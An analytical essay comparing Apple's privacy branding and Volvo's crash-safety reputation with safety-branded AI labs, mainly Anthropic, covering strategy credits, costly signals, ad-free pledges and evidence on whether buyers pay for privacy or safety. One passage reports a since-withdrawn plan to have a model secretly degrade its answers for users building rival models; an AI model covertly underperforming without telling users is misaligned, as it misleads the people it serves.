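# Apple's privacy stance and Volvo's safety branding as analogies for safety-branded AI companies

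## Apple, Volvo and the AI companies compared with them

Apple, the American company behind the iPhone, made privacy a reason to buy its products, and Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker, did the same with protection in a crash. Other firms in their industries mostly treated these as costs. In business, giving buyers a reason other than price to choose a company's product is called differentiation. A public position that does this, such as "we protect your privacy", is a stance.

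Some AI developers have taken a stance on safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest. People explaining the company, including one of its founders, have compared it to phone and car makers. The comparisons range from favorable to critical.

### Apple and Volvo

Apple makes most of its money from devices, chiefly the iPhone, so it has less use for its customers' data than a company that depends on advertising. The technology analyst Ben Thompson calls a virtue that comes this easily a "strategy credit". In June 2010 Steve Jobs, then chief executive, told a conference audience that privacy means people know what they are signing up for, in plain English, and that companies should keep asking them. His successor, Tim Cook, used privacy to contrast Apple with its rivals, writing in an open letter in September 2014 that Apple sells products and does not build profiles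 of its users to sell to advertisers. In 2016 he refused to have Apple write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and in October 2018, in a speech to data-protection officials in Brussels, he called privacy a "fundamental human right". In January 2019, during the CES electronics show in Las Vegas, Apple put up a huge billboard reading "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone", and that spring it ran television advertisements on the same theme.

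Apple has since built the stance into its products, most contentiously with App Tracking Transparency, the 2021 rule that apps must ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. It now also uses the stance to criticize AI companies. In June 2026 its software chief, Craig Federighi, called privacy in AI "non-negotiable" and complained of firms that pursue AI for its own sake, according to Telecomlive's *Apple’s AI boss Craig Federighi has a message for OpenAI, Anthropic*. The promise has a limit that users may not notice, since Apple "has zero control over what happens inside TikTok" or any other company's app, as the analyst Evans (2026) points out.

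Volvo is a much smaller company in its own industry, selling well under a million cars a year while Toyota sells about ten million. Its founders, Assar Gabrielsson and Gustaf Larson, released their first car in Gothenburg in 1927. The company traces its emphasis on safety to their maxim that people drive cars, so safety must guide everything that goes into one. Volvo has called safety its guiding aim for most of its history, and its best-known contribution is the three-point seat belt of 1959. In the late 2000s it set a target that by 2020 nobody should be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo. The wording of this target matters for the comparison with AI because it covers the people inside the car, who are mostly the buyer and the buyer's family.

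### The safety-branded labs

A safety-branded lab is an AI developer that presents its care about AI risk as a reason to trust it, buy from it or work for it. Anthropic is the main example. Dario Amodei, then vice president for research at OpenAI, resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues, including his sister Daniela. The seven founded Anthropic in early 2021.

Accounts of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI differ but are compatible. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, attributes the split partly to differences over safety. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, cites a person who spoke to Dario Amodei at the time and said that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders. Amodei himself would say only that it came down to trust and shared values. Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, prefers to say that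 the group was running towards a company that put safety and responsibility first, as she did in an interview at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) introduces.

The founders built the stance into the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board may weigh a stated mission against investors' returns. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members hold no shares, elects part of the board. It is doubtful how much the trust restrains anyone, because the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Anthropic is also no longer the small, poorly funded lab that Perrigo described as an underdog. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it had raised $141 billion and still held most of it.

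The share sale also led to attacks on the label itself. In a statement in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. "Safety-branded" describes how a company presents itself, whether or not the company is safe.

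Two other labs have taken the stance in different forms. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which was meant to free it from pressure to earn returns for investors. Its 2018 charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), went further. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Apple would be unlikely to make a similar promise about Samsung. OpenAI added a profit-seeking arm in 2019 and now competes with Anthropic for the same business customers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two others in June 2024, said it would sell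 nothing until it had built its only planned product, a safe superintelligence. Until then, it has investors and recruits to impress but no customers who could reward it.

### Two things people mean by AI safety

A safe car protects its buyer. The word "safe" has two meanings when applied to AI, and much confusion about Anthropic comes from switching between them.

Customer-facing safety means protecting the buyer of an AI product through reliable answers, data privacy and resistance to misuse by outsiders. Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI system causes or enables very large harm, mostly to people who are not its developer's customers. According to McDowell, when the Stanford interviewer asked Daniela Amodei what she meant by AI safety, her answer covered chemical and biological weapons and cyberwarfare, then child safety and users' wellbeing. She admitted that the term had become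 overloaded.

Asked next about the tension between safety and revenue, she replied that until recently the two had been "100% in alignment", because businesses do not want a model that hallucinates (states falsehoods as fact) or produces harmful output. That is believable, but her examples are of harms that matter to customers. A bank that buys Claude gains directly from fewer errors. As a customer, it gains very little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a pathogen, and it may lose something if the safeguard slows its own work. Her brother describes this second kind of harm in Perrigo's profile, where he says that the company's structure lets it do the right thing when something affects "people outside the market transaction who didn't consent to that transaction". Economists call such effects externalities.

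Daniela Amodei did add that a tension over timing has now appeared. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release in spring 2026 because attackers could have used it to break into computer systems, and it wanted those systems patched first. Customers who believed in cyber defence still wanted the model.

A sharper conflict came that June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added guardrails. The company announced that it would keep the data from all use of the model for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the records to catch people getting around the guardrails. Ben Thompson, who described the change in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* in his newsletter, Stratechery, pointed out that nothing, such as storage with a third party, would stop Anthropic from training on the data later. Customers gave up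 privacy so that the company could watch for misuse, much, though not all, of which would hurt somebody else. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), which announced a remedy in September, noted that some of the misuse involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to spot without monitoring. The remedy keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls, which answers much of Thompson's complaint. Anthropic said that it had worked the system out with more than 100 customers, who had a say because they pay. The people whom a cyberattack or an engineered disease would hurt have no comparable way to bargain.

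The October filing contains both meanings. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing covered risks to shareholders at length but had little on risks to everyone else. Some of that imbalance arises because securities law requires companies to describe risks to investors, but it still fairly reflects whom a company has to answer to when it sells something.

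### Who has compared them, and what they claimed

In the same June 2026 essay, Thompson wrote that Apple is probably the company most like Anthropic, because it has always presented moves that served its own interests as ways of looking after its users. He added that Apple often did right by them.

He argues that Anthropic's safety reasons repeatedly coincide with its commercial interests. Anthropic gives safety as its reason for keeping customers' data, and usage data is what a lab most needs to improve its models. He expects it to cite safety again when restricting outside developers' access to its models, while it builds more of its own products for end users, where the profits are likely to be. It also planned to weaken Fable 5, without telling the user, whenever someone used it to develop a rival frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability of its time). It said it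 worried that other developers would speed up without adequate safeguards. Anthropic backed down and agreed to pass such requests openly to an older model, but denying competitors its best model helps its business whatever the motive.

Thompson thinks the company's safety explanations work because its leaders sincerely believe them, and that this belief aligns the company's mission and business with the researchers it wants to hire. He says he both respects and fears this. He can choose not to use a smartphone, but he could not so easily avoid a superintelligence built by people sure of their own good intentions.

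The essay explains the pattern better than the exceptions, at least one of which is large. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and chose to keep testing it instead of releasing it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo thinks the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It also won the company credibility among people who worry about AI, but nobody would have chosen it as a way to make money.

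Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had already made a comparison with cars in March 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him how an AI company could behave better than it has to when half a dozen or more rivals are competing hard. Clark answered that AI companies were like carmakers selling mostly to teenagers, who ask how fast the car goes and whether it comes in red. Businesses that run fleets were starting to arrive, and they ask about seat belts and accident rates because those affect their liability. He expected these buyers to change what companies compete on as their numbers grew. Clark didn't name a carmaker, but the kind he described more or less matches Volvo.

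Clark had put his hopes in better information about AI systems, but Cowen replied that information only helps with private value, the part of a decision that the buyer personally gains or loses by. People know a great deal about global warming, he said, and most of them still eat meat. Clark answered that shared measurements can lead to policy, as records of carbon dioxide in the air helped to move large amounts of capital. That may be right, but it relies on governments for much of what he had first expected customers to do. Clark's fleet buyer also cares about accident rates partly because the law makes a fleet pay for the people its drivers hit. Cowen pointed out that this liability is still very unclear for AI.

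Gioino compares AI companies with airlines instead, and is more pessimistic. Airlines, she writes, learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising. By the 1930s they were avoiding pictures of mountains, night flying and maintenance work, since each might make a traveller think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s with a campaign of reassurance, and in 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. She thinks Anthropic is making Pan Am's mistake, and cites a television advertisement that opened on a burning house and went on to rows of tombstones. In her view, engineers and corporate buyers may take such warnings as diligence, while the general public learns that AI is dangerous, including Anthropic's. The polls she relies on show widespread distrust of AI, but they cannot separate the effect of Anthropic's warnings from that of everything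 else people have heard about the technology. Volvo, by contrast, talked about crashes for decades without putting people off its cars, perhaps because drivers already accept that cars crash and want to know which ones protect them best. It is not yet clear whether the public thinks about AI the way it thinks about cars or the way it thinks about planes.

The analogy raises four questions. The first is whether such a stance is profitable. Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic's "essential bet" was that safer technology makes more money. The second is whether the stance lasts once it reduces sales, as holding back Mythos threatened to. The third is whether it spreads to competitors, as Dario Amodei hopes when he talks of a "race to the top" on safety. The fourth is whether it shows that the company means what it says, when following the principle is so often profitable too.

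## Why a principle can cost one company little and its rivals a lot

In June 2013, days after newspapers revealed that US intelligence was collecting data from large technology companies, Apple published a statement on customer privacy. The company said it could not read iMessage and FaceTime conversations, because only the sender and receiver could decrypt them. It also said it chose not to keep some kinds of information, and did not store people's locations, map searches or requests to its assistant Siri in a form that identified them.

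Ben Thompson coined the term "strategy credit" in a Stratechery article, *Strategy Credit*, for an "uncomplicated decision" that makes a company look good beside others facing "much more significant trade-offs". It is the opposite of a strategy tax, a handicap that a company puts on one product to serve its wider goals. For example, Microsoft had just released Office for the iPhone but not the iPad, which was bad for Office and good for Windows tablets. One of his examples of a credit was Google's decision to make its Android phone software open source. Google earned its money from advertising, so it could give software away more easily than a company whose income came from selling it.

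Thompson noted that Apple still kept data its business used, such as customers' credit card details. He thought the privacy decision deserved neither praise nor blame. The same decision would have hurt Google and Facebook, because advertisers pay more to reach people the seller knows a lot about. Peters, in *How Apple weaponized privacy*, applied Thompson's term to a later Apple privacy page, which he called "a bullet aimed at rival business models". He added that the sales pitch got stronger with every Facebook data breach. Apple could therefore benefit from its rivals' troubles without doing anything new.

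### The arithmetic

As a hypothetical example, suppose a device seller makes $300 in profit on each customer's device and another $5 from the customer's data. An advertising company makes $60 per customer, all from data. Both adopt a privacy rule that halves their income from data but attracts 2% more customers to each company.

| Illustrative profit per original customer | Device seller | Advertising company |
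|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | $305.00 | $60.00 |
| After data income halves | $302.50 | $30.00 |
| After 2% more customers arrive | $308.55 | $30.60 |

The device seller ends up $3.55 ahead and the advertising company $29.40 behind, although they adopted the same rule and the public liked it equally well. To break even, the device seller needs about 0.8% more customers, while the advertising company needs to double its customer base.

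More generally, if data brings in a share *m* of a company's profit and the rule removes a fraction *s* of that profit, the rule raises total profit if the number of customers grows by more than *sm* / (1 − *sm*). The two companies differ only in *m*, which is under 2% for the first and 100% for the second.

Unlike the device seller in this example, Apple also profits indirectly from advertising, since Google pays it billions of dollars a year to be the iPhone's default search engine. The example also assumes the rule is equally attractive at both companies. An advertising company with a bad reputation might win back more people by adopting it, but it is hard to think of a privacy rule that would double Google's users.

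### Volvo's rivals also sold cars

Apple's business model let it protect privacy cheaply, but Volvo's gave it no similar advantage on safety. Volvo sold cars, as did Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, and none of them depended on dangerous cars in the way that Facebook depended on personal data. A stronger door or a better seat belt added to the cost of a car whoever built it.

Volvo's advantage came partly from being small, because a small carmaker can design its whole range for a minority of buyers. People buy roughly 80 million cars a year worldwide. If one buyer in a hundred chooses a brand for its crash protection, that group buys 800,000 cars, which is more than Volvo sells. The same number would be about 8% of Toyota's sales, and Toyota also has to please people who mainly want a cheap car.

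Volvo had also built up expertise. Nils Bohlin, who designed its 1959 seat belt, had earlier worked on ejector seats for Saab's aircraft, and from 1970 a Volvo team investigated real crashes involving its cars. A company that has done such work for decades should get more protection out of each dollar than one that is just starting.

In an invented example, every carmaker earns a profit of $2,000 per car before adding a set of safety features. The features cost Volvo $200 per car and a less experienced rival $300. They bring Volvo 15% more buyers, because many of its potential buyers care about safety, and bring the rival 2% more. Volvo's profit per original buyer rises to $2,070, and the rival's falls to $1,734. The rival loses 13% of its profit, while the advertising company in the earlier example lost almost half.

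A rival carmaker can also close the gap by hiring engineers, buying parts from the same suppliers or waiting for the features to get cheaper, all while making money exactly as before. Facebook could not match Apple's position without changing how it made money. So a different business model explains Apple's case but not Volvo's, which is a more ordinary case of a company serving a niche well. If this is right, rivals should find Volvo's stance easier to copy than Apple's.

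### Advertising in chatbots

Thompson lists his June 2026 essay on Anthropic under *Strategy Taxes and Credits* on Stratechery, alongside several articles about Apple. Of Anthropic's decisions, its refusal to put advertising in Claude fits the term best, but the essay does not discuss it.

Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude ad-free, days after OpenAI announced plans for ads in some versions of ChatGPT, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*. Users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, and advertisers would have no influence over Claude's answers. The company gave its reasons in *Claude is a space to think*. People tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertisers can explore stress or habits, while advertising adds an incentive to look for something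 to sell. Even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for keeping people talking, though the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic also worried that advertising would tend to spread once it became part of revenue targets.

Dario Amodei had made a similar argument a few months earlier. He told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that consumer businesses tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them an incentive to make their products addictive. He gave "AI slop" and "AI girlfriends" as the likely results. He did not object to such products in principle but doubted that these incentives would produce good ones. He said that selling to businesses brought Anthropic's incentives on safety closer to those of its customers.

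The company then turned the pledge into a television campaign that made fun of ads in ChatGPT. The campaign won the Film Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June, as Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* reports. According to the same article, a later commercial raised earnest questions about trust and jobs, and some viewers found it somewhat hypocritical from a company helping to cause the upheaval. In the article's account, a brand that calls itself the better choice invites people to judge all its later advertising by that standard. That scrutiny is a real but modest drawback of the stance.

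Giving up advertising cost Anthropic almost nothing in current income, so *m* in the formula was zero. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, all from metered use of its models and from subscriptions. Analysts at PitchBook (2026) put businesses' share of its revenue at 80%.

OpenAI has more to lose, though less than the advertising company in the example. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and advertising helps pay for the free version, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In August the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at an annualized rate. OpenAI's finance chief said the rate had reached $3 billion by early December, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion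 Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI has projected about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, so advertising makes up roughly 6% to 9% of revenue. The comparison is rough because it sets a recent annualized rate, inflated by Cyber Monday, against revenue for a full year.

On these figures, an increase of less than a tenth in OpenAI's other income would offset what it would lose today by matching Anthropic's pledge. Most of the income it would give up is in the future, and it would also lose a way to serve people who will never pay for a subscription. In its announcement, Anthropic called its own policy "a choice with tradeoffs" and acknowledged that other companies might reasonably decide differently, though its television campaign was less generous to them.

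The pledge not to run ads concerns only the safety of customers. A chatbot without ads may treat its users better, but it is no less likely to help someone make a pathogen.

Anthropic also needs its customers' data more than Apple did. Thompson writes in Stratechery that this need is a major reason why both Anthropic and OpenAI sell subscriptions so far below cost. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of use from Anthropic and $14,000 worth from OpenAI. Because Anthropic needs this data, its decision to keep records of how customers use Fable 5 is a harder test of its principles than its decision to refuse ads, whatever the safety case for keeping them.

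### Costs that every frontier developer faces

Amodei's argument about incentives distinguishes Anthropic from a company that depends on advertising, but much less from OpenAI and Google, which also sell models to businesses. In late 2025, Kahn cited a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at about 20%. OpenAI disputed the numbers and pointed to its more than one million business customers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported data from the payments company Ramp showing that by April 2026 Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time.

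Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell much the same service to the same kind of buyer. If businesses will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, OpenAI and Google can earn that money too. In this market Anthropic looks more like Volvo than Apple. It may have a lead in expertise and a reputation among buyers who care about safety, but competitors can work on both. It also has to watch its prices. One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

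Precautions against catastrophic risk are even harder to count as a strategy credit, because testing a frontier model for longer, or training it later, delays its sale, which is expensive for any developer. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work that included alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

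By a crude estimate, a six-week delay in releasing new models could cost Anthropic between $2 billion and $3 billion in a quarter. Its revenue grew by about 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures. The estimate assumes that all of this growth came from new models, so that the delay pushes future revenue back by six weeks. At the same rate of growth, revenue in an affected quarter would be about 16% lower than without the delay, and the dollar estimate applies that percentage to a quarter the size of the third. The true figure could be much smaller, since growth has other sources, or larger if customers leave for a rival's newer model and stay there. Another developer growing this fast would lose a similar share of its revenue, and Anthropic's lack of advertising does not reduce its own loss.

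If every AI developer slows down together, the leader may keep its lead, so a general slowdown can hurt it less than it hurts companies trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October filing that the company would not slow down alone, because it regarded most of the plan as pointless unless the whole industry took part. Anthropic's delay a month later was only six weeks long, but it went further than he had expected.

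### When a cost says something about motive

A costly signal is an action that reveals a company's motive because a company without that motive would not find the action worthwhile. The idea owes much to the economist Michael Spence, who modeled education this way in 1973. If able people can get a degree more easily than others, employers can take the degree as a sign of ability even when the course taught nothing useful.

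For a company with a stance, let *c* be the cost of acting on the principle. Let *v* be what the company gains when people believe it is sincere, such as customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. A sincere company also values the principle for its own sake, and would give up some further amount *p* for it. The sincere company acts whenever *c* is less than *v* + *p*, while the insincere one acts only when *c* is less than *v*. The action tells them apart when

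*v* < *c* < *v* + *p*.

Below that range both companies act, and above it neither does.

The device seller in the worked example falls below the range. Its privacy rule raises its profit by $3.55 per customer, so a seller that cared nothing about privacy would adopt it just as readily. Someone who gave even odds that the company was sincere should still give even odds after it adopts the rule. They would learn much more if the advertising company adopted the rule and lost $29.40 per customer, because either its managers cared about privacy or they had badly misjudged their customers.

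A strategy credit is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. Apple's 2013 statement showed how Apple made its money, but not what its executives would have done with Facebook's business. The same problem arises with Anthropic's plan to weaken Fable 5 for people building rival models. Thompson, whom Reece (2026) quotes, saw the plan as a "hard-nosed but understandable business decision", while Anthropic's supporters saw it as a regrettable safety measure. Anthropic would behave the same way under either reading, so its decision isn't evidence for one over the other.

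Amodei wants Anthropic to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). This race to the top relies on rivals with no special concern for safety copying a practice because it is profitable. But the less a practice costs rivals to adopt, the less it can show that Anthropic is different from them, and a practice they would adopt for profit cannot show this at all.

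Expensive measures are better evidence of sincerity, but outsiders have to guess at *v* as well as *c*. Holding back the first Claude in 2022 was expensive for Anthropic, but it also earned the young lab credibility. The six-week delay in 2026 came while the company was preparing to sell shares and competing for researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety. A patient but insincere company might pay a lot for that kind of reputation. Both decisions still count in Anthropic's favor, since a company with no concern for safety would have been less likely to make them.

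According to the forum post *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, Anthropic's plan would require the company to accept "genuine tradeoffs" when necessary, by giving up profit from a product, turning away brilliant researchers who don't care about safety, or displeasing investors. Nobody chooses Claude because Anthropic turned away a researcher, so the company gets little public credit for that sacrifice, and an insincere company would have no reason to make it. But outsiders seldom hear about such decisions.

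### Choosing the business for the sake of the principle

Thompson takes the business model as given, but a company's founders choose it. Founders who dislike what advertising does to a product can start a company that sells to businesses instead. Their later refusals to carry ads will look easy because they made the sacrifice at the start. On this view, the evidence of their motive is what they gave up when they chose the model.

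This reply does little to support Apple, which was selling computers in the 1970s, long before anyone could build an advertising business on personal data from the internet. It supports Anthropic better. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has committed itself to "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A company that wanted only to maximize profit would have had no obvious reason to make even this loose commitment.

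The choice of customers is less convincing. Amodei told Kahn that the founders "didn't have any idea" how Anthropic would make money when they started it, and that they found the "synergies" between safety work and business sales later. By the time Claude went on sale in 2023, ChatGPT was already a household name, and businesses were the more promising market for a latecomer. An insincere company in Anthropic's position might well have made the same choice, so this choice may also fail the costly-signal condition.

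Still, users who want a chatbot without ads may not need to know why Anthropic chose its business model. As long as most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for work, it has little to gain from selling ads, whoever runs it. Anthropic's pledge not to run ads protects users less, because the company left itself room to change its mind and promised only to be open about its reasons. It also has a free version to fund and has said it might offer cheaper subscriptions. If Claude someday has a billion users who mostly pay nothing, keeping the pledge will cost Anthropic a lot of money, and people will learn more from its decision then than they could in 2026.

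## Whether buyers and staff reward privacy, crash safety and safer AI

A company that makes almost nothing from its customers' data needs very few extra buyers to profit from protecting that data. It is hard to tell whether even those few exist, because nobody sells privacy on its own. iPhone buyers get privacy along with the camera and screen, and many chose the phone because their friends have one. Economists have tried to get around this by offering people options that differ in little except privacy.

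### What people give up for two dollars or a pizza

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, offered shoppers a choice between privacy and money. At a mall near Pittsburgh, 349 women received a gift card for taking a short survey. Purchases with the $10 card would be anonymous, but the researchers could link purchases with the $12 card to the shopper's name, so anonymity cost $2. Some women already held one card and could swap it for the other, while the rest chose from a written description of both.

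| How the shopper met the choice | Share ending up with the $10 anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Held the anonymous card and could swap it | 52.1% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card described second | 26.7% |
| Held the $12 identified card and could swap it | 9.7% |

About half the shoppers refused to give up their anonymity for $2, but fewer than one in ten would pay $2 to get it. Economists usually explain such gaps by loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing something more than we enjoy gaining it. A fifth group could get both anonymity and the extra $2 on the same card, and nearly all chose that card, so people seem to have understood the offer and to like privacy when it is free.

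Acquisti and colleagues suspect a self-reinforcing cycle, in which people who feel they have privacy value it more and hold on to it, while people who feel they have none give it away. If phones work the same way, a privacy stance should help a company keep customers more than it helps win new ones. An iPhone owner is like the shopper who already holds the anonymous card. An Android owner would have to buy a new phone, which costs far more than $2, and learn to use it. This is only an extrapolation from gift cards, and some of the shoppers may have trusted university researchers with their data more than they would trust a company.

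*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. In the fall of 2014, a student club at MIT offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. The form asked for friends' email addresses, and half the students also got a version of the question that promised a free pizza to share with the friends they named. In that half, 5% entered only invalid addresses to protect their friends when there was no reward, and 2.5% did so when there was a pizza. The pizza had about the same effect on students who had said they cared a lot about privacy as on the others.

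This result is weaker than its fame suggests. Only one student in twenty had refused in this way at first, so the pizza changed the behavior of about one in forty. The questions themselves also differed. Students were first asked to name five friends whose Bitcoin addresses they wanted to know, and then three friends to eat with. And they were giving away their friends' privacy, which they may have valued less than their own.

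Another part of the experiment is more worrying for a company that advertises its privacy. Students who read a short text about encryption, which had no bearing on the choices they faced, then did less to avoid surveillance than students who had not read it. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, the journal version of the study, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) concluded that more information about the trade-offs did not stop people from acting against their stated preferences either.

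Shoppers have paid extra for privacy when they could see it at the moment of buying. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) tested whether displaying shops' privacy practices more prominently would affect what people bought. The products were batteries and sex toys, according to INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011). Shoppers who saw the privacy information paid about 60 cents more on a $15 purchase to use a shop with better practices, even for batteries, while those who did not see it paid no such premium. In a German experiment by Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch, most customers bought DVDs from a shop that asked about their income because it was one euro cheaper than a shop that didn't.

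People say they care about privacy and then sell it for very little. One explanation is that people overstate how much they care in surveys because their answers have no consequences. Another is that they do care, but the harm is vague and far off while the discount is immediate, and protecting themselves takes effort when they are thinking about something else. Athey and colleagues admit that their results fit both. Although a company can earn money only from what people do, it still matters which explanation is right, because if effort is the obstacle, a company that makes privacy effortless should find plenty of demand for it.

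### When refusing takes one tap

Apple ran a rough test of whether users value privacy in April 2021, when App Tracking Transparency began letting iPhone users accept or refuse tracking with one tap. Estimates of how many agreed vary widely. Friedman's *Only 4% of U.S. iOS users choose to be tracked* cites the analytics firm Flurry, which found soon after the launch that only 4% of American users had agreed. In an earlier survey, 47% had said they were allowing tracking. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* gives estimates from the measurement firm Adjust of 16% in May 2021 and 25% a year later. IT Brief UK reported that by 2025 another measurement firm, AppsFlyer, put the rate at just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany.

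The firms' rates probably differ partly because they count different users. Users who block all tracking requests in their settings never see the question, so including them lowers the acceptance rate. Adjust and AppsFlyer also sell services to advertisers, who welcome high acceptance rates. In March 2026, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues still described the evidence for a large fall in consent as anecdotal in *Did Apple’s App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* Even in the figures most favorable to advertisers, about half of users refuse tracking.

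Apple's choice of words accounts for some of the refusals. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 American and British adults either the question Apple makes other companies' apps ask, which is about being "tracked", or the one Apple uses for personalized advertising in its own apps. The tracking question lowered agreement by 12.4 percentage points.

Refusing is also free, like the fifth group's card in Pittsburgh, which nearly everyone took. The prompt shows that many people want privacy when it is free, so Apple can please them by offering it, but not that they would pay more for a phone to get it. The experiments with real money suggest that most would pay little.

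### Ford, Volvo and the saying that safety doesn't sell

Carmakers concluded from a single model year, 1956, that safety doesn't sell. Ford fitted its 1956 cars with stronger door latches and a deep-dished steering wheel that was less likely to impale the driver, and offered seat belts and a padded dashboard as options. Robert McNamara, the head of the Ford division and later US defense secretary, built the year's advertising around this "Lifeguard" package. Chevrolet advertised its powerful engine and outsold Ford. The remark "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars", usually attributed to Henry Ford II, became part of industry lore.

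The sales record is much less clear. Chevrolet outsold Ford in 1956, but it had also done so in 1955, before the campaign. The whole market shrank in 1956 after a record year. By model year, Ford built about 1.41 million cars, 3% fewer than the year before, while Chevrolet's output fell by about 8% to 1.57 million. By calendar-year registrations, however, Ford lost more ground than Chevrolet. About one Ford buyer in seven reportedly ordered the seat belts and around four in ten the padding, which is respectable for new options that cost extra. Ford cut the campaign back during the year, and critics of the industry later said that General Motors had pressed it to do so.

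Lee Iacocca, then a young sales manager for Ford in Philadelphia, tried to sell the padded dashboard by dropping eggs onto the padding from a ladder, but several missed and broke. An offer to sell a 1956 Ford for 20 percent down and $56 a month rescued his district's sales. McNamara took the offer nationwide and credited it with 75,000 extra sales. Iacocca's story is better evidence than the national totals because it compares two ways of selling the same car. Easy credit worked better than the safety pitch, but that doesn't mean no buyers valued safety.

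General Motors failed more clearly in the 1970s, when it planned to sell 100,000 cars a year with optional air bags and sold about 10,000 in three years, although critics blamed dealers for discouraging buyers. By 1990 Iacocca, then running Chrysler, had made the driver's air bag standard in its American-built cars and was boasting about it in advertisements.

Economists have also estimated demand for safety from car prices. They compare models with different death rates, allow for size, power and other features, and work out how much extra buyers pay for a lower risk. Mark Dreyfus and Kip Viscusi did this in 1995 with data on almost 3,000 American households, and their estimates implied that buyers valued a life at between $2.6 million and $3.7 million. At $3 million, a buyer would pay $300 for a feature that cut the chance of a death in the car by one in 10,000 over the car's lifetime.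 Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs give similar figures. The method cannot fully separate safety from other qualities of well-made cars, but the results suggest that buyers care about safety.

Volvo's sales show how many car buyers care enough about safety to choose a brand for it. The company sold a record 763,000 cars in 2024 and about 710,000 in 2025, or a little under 1% of the world market. BMW, which markets driving pleasure at similar prices, sells about three times as many. Volvo's niche has lasted for decades and funded a good deal of research, but it never became most of the market, even for expensive cars.

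Volvo's reputation for safety helped it sell competitive cars but could not make up for an outdated model. In the United States, Volvo sold about 139,000 cars in 2004, 56,000 in 2014 and 125,000 in 2024. Its market share fell from about 0.8% to 0.3% and then recovered, while its reputation for safety hardly changed, so safety does not explain the fall or the recovery. By 2014 its large SUV, the XC90, was a twelve-year-old design, and rivals' cars had become much safer. Sales began to recover after Volvo replaced the XC90.

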